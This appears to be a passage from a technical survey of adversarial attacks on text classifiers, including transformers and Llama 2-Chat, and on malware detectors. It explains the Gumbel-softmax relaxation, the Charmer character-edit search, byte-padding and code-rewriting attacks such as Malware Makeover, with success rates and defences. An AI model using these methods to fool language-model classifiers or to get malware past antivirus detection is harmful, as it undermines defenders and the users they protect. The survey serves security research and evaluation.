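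Most of the tests used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. On a transformer, the design behind current language models, the one-keyword attack's success rate was 17% lower.

### A search over token probabilities

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, dealt with the rounding gap differently. For every position in the text, their attack keeps a probability for each token in the vocabulary and gives the model the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. This continuous relaxation replaces the choice of one token with a mixture of tokens, so the embedding at each position cannot take arbitrary values.

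In the film review, let *p*ₛ and *p*_g be the probabilities of "slow" and "gentle", with the rest on "dull". The lead of "negative" becomes:

2 − 1.6*p*ₛ − 2.8*p*_g

The attack now uses the gradient to compare real words with each other. Only "gentle" works, and the gradient ranks it above "slow" even though it is further from the original.

However, a mixture is not a text, and a network may misclassify an even mix of two words while classifying a text with either word correctly. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores before turning them into probabilities:

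π̃ⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/*T*) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + *g*ᵥ)/*T*)

Θⱼ is the adjustable score of token *j*, *g*ⱼ is the noise, and *T* is a temperature like the one in defensive distillation. If the noisy scores of three tokens are 2, 1 and 0.5, their probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token's probability is above 0.9999. Each random draw at a low temperature is therefore close to a single token, but the gradient still exists.

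The attack minimises the average of this objective over the random draws:

margin loss + λ_lm · (improbability of the text) + λ_sim · (1 − similarity to the original)

The margin loss is the untargeted Carlini–Wagner loss with κ added, so its minimum is zero. The second term penalises unlikely sequences, using a separate language model that predicts each token from those before it. The third uses BERTScore, which matches each original token to the most similar token in the altered text, taking context into account and giving rare words more weight. The second and third terms replace the distance used for images.

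Guo and colleagues start each original token at a score of 12 or 15 and all other tokens at zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original a probability of 84% or 99%, respectively. They run Adam for 100 steps with ten random draws per step, then sample complete texts from the final probabilities until the model misclassifies one or they have sampled 100.

Even a text made of real tokens can change when a program reads it back. The tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the model may then split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after splitting the text again. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack on 1,000 texts per task:

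| Task | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (article topics) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

Each example took about 20 seconds. The same probabilities also produced transfer attacks, since the attacker can keep drawing texts from them and trying them on another model. Texts drawn from probabilities fitted to GPT-2 reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, an earlier method that replaces words by trial and error, reduced it to 10.6% after 213 queries. It also needed the model's scores, while the transfer attack needed only the predicted labels.

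The attack can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. It is also wasteful because it requires 1.5 million scores for a 50-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000, even though most successful examples change only a few tokens.

### Charmer and direct search

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, kept the margin loss but did not use its gradient. Their attack, Charmer, edits characters and measures change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Hello" is one edit from "Hallo" and two from "Haloo".

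Charmer searches for the text within a set number of edits that maximises the untargeted margin loss. Like projected gradient descent, it has no distance term, so the loss doesn't need a floor. A floor would also make candidates harder to rank, because several successful ones could have the same loss.

A text of 100 characters has 201 places for an edit, counting each character and each gap. With an alphabet of 60 characters and the option of deleting, that allows up to 12,261 single edits, and the number grows exponentially with further edits. Charmer shortens the search as follows:

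1. Put a space in each of the 201 places in turn and record the loss.
2. Keep the 20 places with the highest loss.
3. Try every character and deletion at those places, which takes at most 1,220 trials.
4. Keep the edited text with the highest loss, and repeat until the model misclassifies it or the edits run out.

There is no rounding gap, because every candidate is a real text. But the search is greedy, so it can miss a pair of edits that work only in combination.

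Most of the apparent robustness of spelling-based defences to attacks of this kind came from limits on the attacker. One such defence, robust encoding, held Charmer to a success rate of 0.96% on film reviews when the attack followed five rules from earlier evaluations. The attack could not change a word's first letter, its last letter, any word of fewer than four characters, or the same word twice, and it could use only lower-case English letters. Dropping only the last rule raised the success rate to 98.09%, and dropping all five raised it to 100%.

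### Gradients compared with direct search

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also built a gradient version of Charmer. It assigns a weight to each candidate text, feeds the model the weighted mixture of the candidates' embeddings, adjusts the weights by projected gradient ascent, and returns the text with the largest weight. The table compares it with the direct search and with Guo and colleagues' relaxation on BERT classifiers. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of character edits in brackets.

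| Task | Guo and colleagues' relaxation | Charmer with gradients | Charmer with direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 42.1% (17.8) | 86.9% (7.3) | **98.5%** (3.7) |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 98.0% (11.5) | 99.1% (2.1) | **100%** (1.1) |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 47.2% (11.9) | 81.2% (3.5) | **97.7%** (1.9) |
| RTE (similar to MNLI) | 76.6% (9.0) | 72.6% (1.5) | **97.0%** (1.6) |
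| SST-2 (film reviews) | 83.4% (12.2) | 97.5% (2.7) | **100%** (1.5) |

The gradient version of Charmer was faster than the other version on all five tasks but succeeded less often on each. A weighted mixture of texts can have a higher loss than any text in it, so the text with the largest weight may not be the best one, or even adversarial.

The figures for the token relaxation are less certain. It attacks whole tokens, so counting characters puts it at a disadvantage. Abad Rocamora and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested it on AG News with a BERT model from the TextAttack library. It succeeded 42% of the time in the former's tests, but the latter's figures imply about 97%. Guo and colleagues tuned κ and the weight on similarity, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues used default settings, which may explain part of the gap.

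*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applied the Gumbel-softmax to character-level changes. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on AG News, this attack succeeded 86.7% of the time, with 15.7 edits per text. It took almost three minutes per text, compared with about nine seconds for Charmer, another attack.

Direct search also worked on a larger model, Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues asked it to classify texts and computed the margin from its probabilities for the possible answers. On three tasks, a faster version of Charmer changed the answer in 93.5% to 97.1% of cases, with an average of 1.7 to 2.6 edits. The best competing attack on each task succeeded in 64.0% to 90.8% of cases.

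An evaluator with access to a model's weights can use a gradient search as a quick first test, but should check the result with a search over real text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Claudini* (2026) found that standard automated attacks on language models' safeguards can miss weaknesses that other searches find.

### Domain names and records of events

Rounding is easier to control when the rules for a valid input are simple. Malware on an infected computer often generates thousands of domain names and tries them until one connects to the attacker's server. Defenders train classifiers to recognise these names. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024), Drichel, Meyer and Meyer tested such classifiers with 32 white-box attacks. Thirty of the attacks combined one of five searches over character embeddings, including the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, with one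 of six ways of rounding.

Their rounding replaces each vector with the nearest character that the naming rules allow at that position. A hyphen, for example, cannot come first or last. One method of setting the name's length ends the name at the first vector whose nearest symbol is the "empty" one. This discards the changes the attack made after that point, so a second method tries every length from 7 to 63 and keeps the one with the highest loss.

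Nineteen of the 32 attacks got almost every malicious name past ordinary classifiers. Drichel and colleagues then trained classifiers on both the unrounded vectors and the finished names, which made the classifiers much more robust and better at detecting malicious names in general. During this training, the Carlini–Wagner attack stopped finding examples at high values of κ, so they set κ to zero half the time.

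An attack could change a name by any amount, because nobody normally reads these names. A limit could even mislead the defender, since a classifier trained only on small changes might still fail against larger ones.

Bank transactions have stricter rules, because a customer can add a purchase but cannot delete one from the bank's records. In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (2020), Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues replaced rounding with a trained network. An encoder turns the sequence into a single point, a gradient search moves the point, and a decoder turns it back into a sequence. The search minimises the score of a substitute classifier plus λ times a learned estimate of how many symbols have changed.

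The decoder always produces real symbols, but the resulting sequence may have little to do with the original. In a test on news headlines, "tunisian president ben ali reelected" became "bayern hat toshiba got reelected". The learned distance was wrong by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fursov and colleagues therefore measure the true distance after decoding and keep the closest sequence that fools the real classifier.

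### Preservation of meaning

An altered review or news report is adversarial only if a human reader would still consider its original label correct. If an attack replaces "riveting" with "baffling" in a review and the classifier changes its answer from positive to negative, the new answer may well be right. Counting such cases as successes overstates the model's weakness.

Some published examples change the meaning of the original text. One from Guo and colleagues changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which reverses the claim that the model was supposed to judge. Cheng and colleagues changed "north korea" to "north detectives" to make the word "police" appear in a summary. They checked meaning with an automatic sentiment tool, which gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 texts, but a sentence can keep its sentiment while its subject changes. Charmer's edits are much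 smaller, but changing a single letter can still turn "hired" into "fired".

Human ratings are a better test, though the studies below cover word-substitution attacks rather than these three. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree". Texts from the TextFooler attack averaged 3.28, and those from a genetic search 2.70.

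They then used human judgements to set stricter limits on the similarity of words and sentences, added a grammar checker, and ran TextFooler's search again:

| Task | Success with the original limits | Success with the stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (similar to MNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

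The average rating rose to about 4 on the three review datasets, so most of the original successes had depended on changes that the stricter limits exclude. The minimum sentence similarity that matched people's judgements was 0.98. Guo and colleagues had described scores above 0.8 as high, although the two studies may have used different measures.

Morris and colleagues also found that loose limits can make a weaker search look better. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack, but under identical limits the genetic search succeeded more often, with rates of 95.0% versus 91.1% under the original limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the stricter ones. The genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries.

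Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study with 378 participants, nine word-based attacks and more than 3,000 short reviews. Participants gave 28% of the adversarial texts a different label from the original. They disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. For two attacks, BAE and CLARE, participants chose the original label only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For four others, participants were not significantly more or less accurate than on unaltered reviews.

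An adversarial text can keep its label and still look altered. Participants suspected a computer of altering 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the originals. This matters for a phishing email, which has to look natural to its victim, but the readers of a pirated document may not care that someone has altered it to get past a filter.

People can write adversarial texts, and their success rate is another indication of how many valid ones exist. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants replaced words to fool a sentiment classifier. When they also had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural, they succeeded 49% of the time.

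## Programs and malware binaries

Antivirus products increasingly use machine learning to judge whether a program is malicious without running it. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lists Windows Defender and Avast as examples. Some detectors take a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, while others read the program's bytes directly. An attacker tries to alter a malicious program so that the detector classifies it as benign, but the program must still do what it did before. The margin loss needs little change for this task, but the distance term and the gradient search need substantial changes.

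### Bytes, distance and behaviour

A program file, or binary, is a sequence of bytes. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, like a pixel in a greyscale image. But bytes are codes, so neighbouring values can stand for unrelated operations, whereas neighbouring brightness levels look almost the same.

Park, Khan and Yener (2019), in *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation*, give an example in which one byte rises from 200 to 201. The original instruction copies a value from one register (a small store inside the processor) to another. The altered instruction copies a register onto itself, which does nothing. The table compares this edit with a much larger one to bytes that the program never uses, on a scale where the full range of a byte is 1:

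| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of an instruction, by 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | a step disappears |
| 1,000 unused bytes, by 128 each | 1,000 | 15.9 | 0.5 | none |

A small Lp distance does not indicate whether an altered program still works. The attacker needs a functionality-preserving change, one that leaves the program's behaviour the same. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave identically, so researchers either test the altered program or use only edits designed to preserve its behaviour.

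Networks that read raw bytes first look up an embedding for each byte, as language models do for tokens, so the rounding gap appears here too.

### Changing a vector and changing a program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks on a feature vector, the list of numbers that a classifier receives, from attacks on the program itself. A feature mapping φ turns a program *z* into a vector *x* = φ(*z*). Any choice of pixel values produces an image, but many feature vectors correspond to no program, and many programs share the same vector. The mapping therefore usually has no inverse. It usually has no gradient either.

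Pierazzi and colleagues take their objective, *f*ₜ, from Carlini and Wagner. It is the margin loss for a target class *t*, without the floor. An attack in feature space minimises *f*ₜ(*x*) over changes to the vector. An attack on real programs minimises *f*ₜ(φ(*T*(*z*))) over sequences of program edits *T*, and the result has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | For an image | For a program |
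|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | pixel values from 0 to 255 | code that the attacker can add, remove or rewrite automatically |
| Preserved semantics | the picture still shows the same thing | the program still passes tests of its behaviour |
| Plausibility | people do not notice the change | the file looks like ordinary software to an analyst |
| Robustness to preprocessing | the change survives compression | the change survives the removal of unused code |

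For images, one limit on Lp distance covers both the second and third rows. Programs need a separate rule for each.

Adding one feature to a program usually brings others with it, because new code depends on supporting code. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Suppose a linear detector flags any program that scores above zero, and a malicious program scores 2.0. The attacker can add one of two pieces of code:

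| Code added | Effect of the wanted feature | Effect of the side effects | Score expected from the vector | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | +0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | −1.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

A search over feature vectors would choose A, but the detector would still catch the resulting program. B looks inadequate in that search, yet its program evades the detector. Side effects resemble the projection step in projected gradient descent, except that the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

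Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on a real program can exist only if a successful attack on its feature vector exists under the corresponding constraints. They also prove that the reverse holds if the attacker can turn every permitted change to the vector into a valid change to the program. Images largely satisfy that condition because the attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs rarely do.

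Their experiment used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. It tested two detectors: DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack transplanted code from benign apps into malicious ones, choosing pieces by their estimated effect on the score, including side effects. The added code never runs, so the malware's behaviour should not change.

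Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the malicious apps that each detector recognised. Of the 5,952 in the test set, DREBIN recognised 5,330 and missed 10%, while the hardened detector, Sec-SVM, recognised 4,108 and missed 31%. The attack had a 100% success rate against both detectors, excluding apps on which the transplant software crashed.

### Four ways to adapt the attack

Attacks on malware detectors differ in how much of the original method they keep:

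| What the attack changes | What it keeps | What it gives up | What the search produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image of the binary | margin loss, L2 distance and gradient search | nothing, in the simplest version | an image whose program may not run |
| A vector of 0s and 1s | gradients | small changes, and the freedom to alter any feature | a vector that may match no program |
| Added bytes | gradient search over embeddings | any change to the original bytes | a program with extra content |
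| Working code | margin loss, and gradients for comparing candidates | the distance term | a rewritten program |

### Images of binaries

Some detectors arrange a file's bytes in rows and classify the result as a greyscale image. The Carlini–Wagner attack can be applied to such a detector without modification, but it changes bytes that encode instructions as freely as any others. Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, point out that an earlier gradient attack of this type could not guarantee a working program. They and Park and colleagues instead use the adversarial image only as a guide for modifying the program.

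Benkraouda and colleagues first insert blank space between the program's instructions. A mask *M* equals 1 in the new space and 0 everywhere else, and the attack solves:

minimise ‖*M*δ‖₂ + *c*·*f*(*x* + *M*δ) subject to *x* + *M*δ ∈ [−1, 1]

Apart from the mask and the pixel scale, this is essentially the original objective. Minimising it fills the gaps with arbitrary bytes, so a second step replaces each filling with the nearest entry from a list of instruction sequences that have no net effect. If the detector then recognises the malware again, the search resumes from the repaired image. Euclidean distance is a reasonable way to choose the replacements because the detector treats bytes as brightness levels, even though the processor does not.

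The attack succeeded on 172 of 174 programs from one malware family, taking 78 seconds on average and making the files 36% larger. It also succeeded on 9 of 11 much bigger programs from a second family, taking about six hours for each. Benkraouda and colleagues built the detector, a small convolutional network, and trained it on only about 150 benign programs and a similar number of malicious ones, so the result may not apply to a detector trained on a large collection.

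Park and colleagues made adversarial images with FGSM and then the Carlini–Wagner attack. An alignment algorithm inserted harmless instruction sequences into the original program to bring its bytes as close as possible to the adversarial image. Their classifiers assigned malicious programs to families, so any wrong family counted as a success. This is an easier goal than making a malicious program pass as benign.

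| Classifier | No attack | Random insertions | One round of the attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 85.1% | 20–30% | 44.4% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 86.6% | 20–30% | 46.0% | 0% |
| InceptionV3 (transfer only) | 86.1% | 40–50% | 50.0% | 27.0% |

The figures are classification accuracy. Park and colleagues write that their method consistently beat random insertion. The full attack did clearly better than random insertion on all three networks, but a single round did worse on the first two. These classifiers were fragile to begin with, probably because each insertion shifts all the bytes after it and so rearranges the image.

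### Vectors of zeros and ones

When each feature is either present or absent, every change has size 1. The L∞ distance is then 1 for any altered vector, and the L2 distance is the square root of L0, so four changes give an L0 of 4 and an L2 of 2. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) choose L0 in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* because it counts the changes directly. The main restriction in these attacks is on which features may change.

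In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted the saliency map attack, rather than the Carlini–Wagner attack, to malware. Their version can add features to an app but not remove them, because removing one could break the malware. Each round adds the permitted feature that most makes the app look benign. On networks trained with the DREBIN collection of Android apps, the attack misled the classifier on up to 85% of malicious apps.

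To keep the vectors realistic, Grosse and colleagues allowed new entries only in the manifest, which lists an app's permissions and components. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could detect and discard unused permissions before classification. The attack therefore satisfies the first two kinds of constraint better than the fourth.

Podschwadt and Takabi compared twelve attacks on such vectors, but did not include the Carlini–Wagner attack. On a DREBIN network with 500 features, evasion rates ranged from 0% to 33%, and the network missed 5.6% of the malware even without an attack. Several of the same attacks reached 100% on a second dataset, which had only 398 apps.

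The best result on the DREBIN network came from the saliency map method, with which Grosse and colleagues had reached 85%. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that the attack did worse in their tests because cutting about 550,000 features to 500 left it fewer to change. Grosse and colleagues, however, found that removing features gave no protection and could make attacks easier. The studies used different networks and selected features differently, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear.

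### Added bytes

Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, left all of the program's working bytes unchanged to avoid damaging it. Their attack adds a block of up to 999 bytes where the program never executes it. It takes gradient steps on the block's embeddings until the detector's classification changes, then rounds each embedding to the nearest byte. Any byte value is safe inside the block, so rounding cannot break the program, though it can undo the attack. The attack uses an ordinary classification loss instead of the margin loss.

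Kreuk and colleagues attacked MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a whole file, after training it to 97% accuracy. Their attack evaded it about 99% of the time with either the L2 or the L∞ version of the gradient. A block made for one file also worked 75% of the time when placed in another.

MalConv's design helps explain these results. The network slides a set of filters along the file and keeps only each filter's highest output, much as PointNet does with a point cloud. The added block therefore only needs to produce higher outputs than the malicious code, and does not have to hide it. In the file that Kreuk and colleagues examined, the maximum moved into the block.

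How well the method works depends heavily on the detector. When Park and colleagues tried it on their image classifiers, it lowered the small network's accuracy only from 85.1% to 83.2%.

### Malware Makeover

The attack in *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021) changes code that the program executes. It builds on software diversification, a security technique that produces many versions of a program with the same behaviour so that an exploit written for one may fail on another. One kind of edit replaces instructions with equivalent ones in the same place. The other moves code elsewhere in the file and adds instructions with no net effect.

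This attack keeps the Carlini–Wagner margin loss but drops the distance term. Every candidate is supposed to preserve the program's behaviour, so a small change has no special value. The only limit on size is a cap of 1%, 3% or 5% on how much the second family of edits may enlarge the file.

The attack goes through the program one function at a time. It generates random edits to the function and keeps an edit only if:

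*g* · (E(new) − E(old)) > 0

E gives the embeddings of the function's bytes, and *g* is the gradient of the lead that "benign" has over "malicious". Suppose the embeddings have only two coordinates and *g* is (2, −1):

| Candidate edit | Change in the embeddings | Product with *g* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | keep |
| B | (−0.3, 0.4) | −1.0 | reject |
| C | (0.4, 1.0) | −0.2 | reject |

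This attack uses the gradient to choose between programs that already exist, so it needs no rounding, unlike the original attack, which follows the gradient to a new point. The test can be wrong because a gradient is accurate only for small moves, and replacing one byte with another can be a large move in the embedding space. An edit that passes may therefore make the program look *more* malicious. Lucas and colleagues reduce this risk by recalculating the gradient before they alter each function.

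The tests used 100 malicious programs and three similar networks, MalConv, AvastNet and Endgame. MalConv and AvastNet had recognised all 100 programs as malicious with high confidence. The detection threshold was set so that a detector would wrongly flag only 0.1% of benign programs, and each attack had ten attempts per program.

| Edits | Programs that evaded detection at least once |
|---|---|
| Random edits of both families, no gradient | at most 4% |
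| Equivalent instructions only | at most 52% |
| Moved code, any of the three size limits | at least 92% |
| Moved code, 5% limit | 99% on AvastNet, 100% on the others |

With both families of edits and the 5% limit, 97% of individual attempts succeeded on MalConv and 95% on AvastNet. Edits of the same kinds achieved almost nothing when made at random, so the gradient accounts for nearly all of the success. This was not true of the image classifiers that Park and colleagues attacked.

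A black-box version queries the detector after each edit and keeps the edit if the predicted probability that the program is benign rises. It evaded MalConv with 95% of the programs, AvastNet with 92% and Endgame with 59%. Endgame was therefore much more robust than MalConv, although Lucas and colleagues describe both it and AvastNet as only slightly more robust.

They also submitted altered malware to 68 commercial antivirus products. The median number of products that detected a program fell from 55 for the originals to between 33 and 36 for the altered versions. Random edits alone lowered it to about 43, so more than half of the drop did not depend on the optimisation. Some products probably relied on fixed signatures that any rewriting would disturb.

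### Defences against the rewritten programs

Lucas and colleagues tried several defences. One fills every section that contains no instructions with zeros. Another rewrites each program into a standard form before classification, which should cancel out any choice between equivalent instructions. The last blanks out a random quarter of the instruction bytes.

| Defence | Attack | Success rate with the defence |
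|---|---|---|
| Blank the sections without instructions | added bytes (Kreuk and colleagues) | below 15% in most cases |
| Blank the sections without instructions | moved code, 5% limit | 92% on MalConv |
| Rewrite into a standard form | equivalent instructions | 3% on Endgame, down from 62% |
| Blank a random quarter of instruction bytes | both families of edits, 5% limit | 0–20%, down from 83–100% |

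The first defence is effective against added bytes, but it misclassified 7% of benign programs as malware, far above the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Lucas and colleagues treat as normal for antivirus software. The standard form works only against edits that the defender has anticipated. It does not undo moved code, and an attacker can make it hard for an automatic tool to tell which of the added instructions matter.

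Random blanking gave the most promising results, with success rates of 0–20%, but the attacker in that test did not know about it. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise the average result over many random masks, the approach that defeated randomised image defences in 2018.

They ruled out adversarial training because it was too slow. An attack took between 283 and 4,424 seconds on average, depending on the edits, so one pass through the training data would have taken several weeks on their machines. They recommend combining learned detectors with methods that do not use machine learning.

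### A common form for the attacks

Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, fit these attacks on Windows programs into one optimisation problem:

minimise *L*(*f*(φ(*h*(*z*, *t*))), *y*) over *t*

The function *h* edits the program *z* without changing its behaviour, and *t* is the set of adjustable settings for the edit, such as the values of added bytes. The detector's score is *f*, *y* is the label "benign", and *L* is the loss. A description of a gradient attack specifies the loss, the permitted edits, the step taken in feature space, and the method for converting the resulting features back into a program.

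Demetrio and colleagues classify seven gradient attacks this way, and only an early version of the one in *Malware Makeover* uses the Carlini–Wagner loss. The other six minimise the malware score. With two classes, the choice of loss should rarely matter, because the score rises and falls with the difference between the two logits, so both losses push in the same direction. The choice does matter when a detector's score is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1 and the gradient vanishes, as happened with the ballot classifiers.

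How an attack converts embeddings back into a program matters more. In tests on 104 malware samples, attacks that converted embeddings to bytes only at the end had little effect on most of the networks. One reason was that an attack could succeed on the embeddings but fail after conversion to a real file, as happened with the summarisation attacks of Cheng and colleagues. Another was that some networks read only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so bytes added after that point could not affect them.

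One of the new attacks did worse with full access to MalConv than with queries alone. The gradient was almost zero at the bytes it could change, but a genetic search over the same bytes succeeded. A white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is a standard sign of an unusable gradient, and this happened without any defence. The cause is probably that MalConv keeps only the highest filter outputs, so bytes that contribute to none of them receive no gradient.

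Demetrio and colleagues also tested networks trained on more than ten times as much data, and these were less robust to almost every white-box attack. A detector based on decision trees and hand-designed features resisted all the attacks transferred from the networks, but a query attack that added content from benign programs got past it.

### Did the altered programs still work?

Evasion is useless to an attacker if the malware no longer runs, and the studies differ widely in how they checked this:

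| Study | Altered programs that the researchers ran |
|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | each altered app, installed and started on an emulator |
| Lucas and colleagues | ten malicious programs in a sandbox, ten benign ones by hand, and a stress-testing tool |
| Kreuk and colleagues | an unstated number, with identical behaviour graphs before and after |
| Demetrio and colleagues | some during development, but not all 104 samples |
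| Benkraouda and colleagues | none reported |
| Park and colleagues | none reported |

An app that starts has not been ruined, but some of its functions may no longer work. Ten successes out of ten are also weak evidence that a method works in general. If 26% of the rewritten programs were broken, a random sample of ten would still contain no broken ones about 5% of the time.

Studies without such tests rely on each edit being harmless by design, but the software that makes the edits must also be correct. Lucas and colleagues found significant bugs in the diversification tool they started from, including faulty checks on the order in which a program reads and writes memory. Inserting harmless instructions carries a similar risk because it shifts the code that follows, so every reference to a shifted location must be updated. The success rates of Benkraouda, Park and their colleagues are best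 read as how often the classifier was fooled.

### The value of unrealistic attacks

Attacks on vectors and images are far easier to run than attacks on real programs, so evaluators have a reason to use them even when the results could not exist as software. Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem supports one such use. If a defender can *prove* that no permitted change to a vector fools the detector, then no real program covered by those constraints can fool it either.

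A successful attack on a feature vector is weaker evidence of vulnerability than a successful attack on an image, because there may be no program that produces the altered vector. The attack's success rate can therefore make a detector look weaker than it is.

Tests can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Podschwadt and Takabi let the saliency map attack change at most 25 features. Real attackers have no such limit, because they can add any number of harmless features without changing how the malware behaves, and one transplanted piece of code can change many features as a side effect. A detector that withstands 25 changes may fail against a real program with 100.

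Both errors appeared in the 2026 tests by Silva and colleagues on network-traffic records. Their unconstrained attack produced almost no realistic records and fooled the model less often than an attack that followed the rules for each field.

Unrealistic examples could still be useful for training, since they are easy to produce in large numbers. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection on unrealistic examples, then attacked them with realistic ones. Depending on the task, unrealistic examples protected a model as well as realistic ones did or helped only a little. A defender therefore has to test the trained model against realistic attacks before relying on it.

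Training on examples built from harmless instructions does not guarantee robustness either. Park and colleagues retrained their classifiers once on such examples and then attacked them again. The small network's accuracy under attack rose from 6.5% to 7.8%, while InceptionV3's fell from 27% to 6%.
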